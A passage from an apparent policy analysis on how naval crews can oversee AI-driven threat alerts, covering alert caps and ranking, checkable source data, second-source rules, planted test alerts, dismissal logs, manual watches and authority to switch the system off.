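The comparison between Patriot and Aegis crews is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of training or culture. Patriot crews were defending troops against ballistic missiles with many friendly aircraft overhead, and they had fewer people and poorer links to other units than a cruiser has. Aegis crews have also made terrible mistakes, including on Vincennes in 1988 and on Gettysburg, which shot down an American jet a month after CSET published its study.

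The Patriot crew accepted the machine's wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew misread correct data. More distrust of the machine might have saved the Tornado but would not have saved the airliner. In both cases the crew needed to see that two pieces of evidence conflicted.

Advocates of speed, officers like Babick and the critics all say that people should exercise judgement. They disagree mainly about whether training and accountability are enough to make a person under pressure reject a wrong alert. Navies could measure this, and some of the steps for improving oversight would produce the data.

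### Limiting and ranking alerts

A cap on alerts per watch depends on how many a person can check. If an officer can spare one hour of a four-hour watch, and each check takes three minutes, the limit is 20 alerts. With the earlier detector at its most sensitive setting, the first 20 of about 255 alerts would include fewer than 0.4 true ones on average. If a stricter threshold reduced the total to 20 alerts, about 3.6 of them would be true on average. The laboratory evidence that false alarms slow people's responses also supports a cap.

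At the stricter threshold, the software would miss more contacts of concern, about 1.4 of the five compared with 0.25 before. A hard limit on alerts would also be dangerous, because an opponent could use up the quota with harmless boats and then attack. The number works better as a warning that the ship needs another person on watch or a different threshold. Urgent alerts should always get through.

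Ranking alerts has a smaller drawback than using a stricter threshold because it does not delete any of them. If all 255 alerts were waiting at once, which seldom happens on a real watch, the 20 with the highest scores would be the same 20 that the stricter threshold selects. The operator may also assume that the alerts ranked first are true, but even in the top 20, about four in five would be false.

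### Evidence an operator can check

With source data on demand, the operator can open the radar track, camera image or document behind an alert. Babick asks for this, and the directive requires data sources that relevant personnel can audit. At 20 seconds per alert, checking the source takes less than seven minutes a watch for 20 alerts, but 85 minutes for 255. Students who could ask for more detail did so on fewer than half of their missions. The display should therefore show one or two of the most useful facts automatically and let the operator open the rest with a click. The person judging the alert may not be cleared to see some source material, in which case somebody with access has to check it first.

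The case for marking AI-derived claims rests mainly on the false report about the Chinese cargo ship. One incident known from unnamed sources is weak evidence, but marking claims takes little effort. The mark has to stay with the claim when someone copies it into another document. It could also quickly become uninformative if analysts use AI to draft nearly every report and all of those reports carry it. A more useful mark would identify the particular claim, link it to the original evidence and name the person who compared the two, or state that nobody has compared them.

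Adding a second independent source changes the results most. In the earlier example, about 26% of the alerts that an operator confirmed were true. If a second source is as accurate as the operator and its errors are independent of the operator's, about 86% of the alerts that both confirm are true. However, requiring both to agree also rejects more real threats, raising expected misses from about 0.7 to 1.2 of the five real threats.

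Requiring a second independent source is worth the delay before a boarding, when there is usually time and a mistake could start a fight. Two reports that repeat the same chatbot's answer count as one source, as do two displays of the same AIS message. When the decision is whether to fire, the rule needs an exception for a missile already on its way. Sheffield's own receivers were blocked, so a crew forbidden to respond until they confirmed Glasgow's warning would have had to wait until the missile arrived. Chaff and other defensive steps that harm nobody should never need a second source, but a shot at an unidentified aircraft or boat should need one unless the target is already attacking.

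### Finding out whether people check

Planted test alerts show how often operators accept wrong alerts and dismiss right ones. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. Two tests in each four-hour watch would give 360 in a month, or 30 for each of 12 operators. That is enough to estimate an operator's 90% success rate to within about 11 percentage points. The tests should include false alerts that a careful operator would reject, or operators will be rewarded only for agreeing with the machine.

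Each test takes attention from real contacts, and somebody might act on a test as if it were real. The system should therefore reveal each test as soon as the operator has decided, keep it out of the weapons displays, and stop all tests when the ship is in danger. If only one real contact of concern appears in that month alongside 360 tests, a sailor could reasonably assume that any convincing alert is a drill. The tests are therefore safe only if dismissing a suspected test without checking it counts as a failure.

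Logging dismissals would record what crews do with ordinary alerts, which inquiries do not cover. The log should show who dismissed the alert, what they looked at and whether they ran out of time. The Senate committee's proposed records and incident repository would serve a similar purpose. At 20 alerts a watch and six watches a day, a ship has 120 alerts a day. A second person who reviewed one in 20 would examine six a day, which would take an hour at ten minutes each.

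The main drawback of the log is how people react to it. If a captain uses it to punish mistakes, operators will protect themselves by passing every alert upwards, and the watch officer will have to deal with the false alarms. If operators have to choose a reason from a menu, many will soon choose the first one. The navy would do better to keep routine reviews separate from discipline, and to treat a rise in "no time to check" as the reason given as a sign that the alert threshold or the staffing is wrong.

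### Working without the system

Drills without the system help counter dependence on it, which Babick considers the subtler risk of AI aboard ship. He points to celestial navigation, which American crews forgot within a generation of getting GPS and the navy is still trying to recover. Students in the submarine experiments returned to manual work reasonably well, but they had used the software for hours, not years. One manual watch a week would be about 2% of a ship's watches. Crews would miss some contacts that the software might have caught, so these watches are safest in quiet waters, with a separate team still monitoring the alerts. Comparing the two teams' lists afterwards would also reveal contacts that people noticed but the software missed, which are absent from alert logs.

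The rules most clearly support the authority to switch the system off. Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for deactivating functions, and NATO's principles call for the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. The White House memorandum says no company should be able to disable or materially change a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This implies that somebody in the navy has to approve important changes when a company updates its software on a ship at sea.

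Switching the alert system off is dangerous because the next attack may come while it is off. Smaller steps are often enough. When jamming has made one type of alert useless, a watch officer could mute it for an hour and then tell the captain. The software would keep recording, and only the captain could decide to shut it down completely. The watch officer's role would resemble the duty of the officer of the deck to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre and report the refusal. But the officer of the deck can refuse because he or she knows how to handle the ship. A watch officer whose team has never worked without the software will be reluctant to switch it off, even if written orders allow it.
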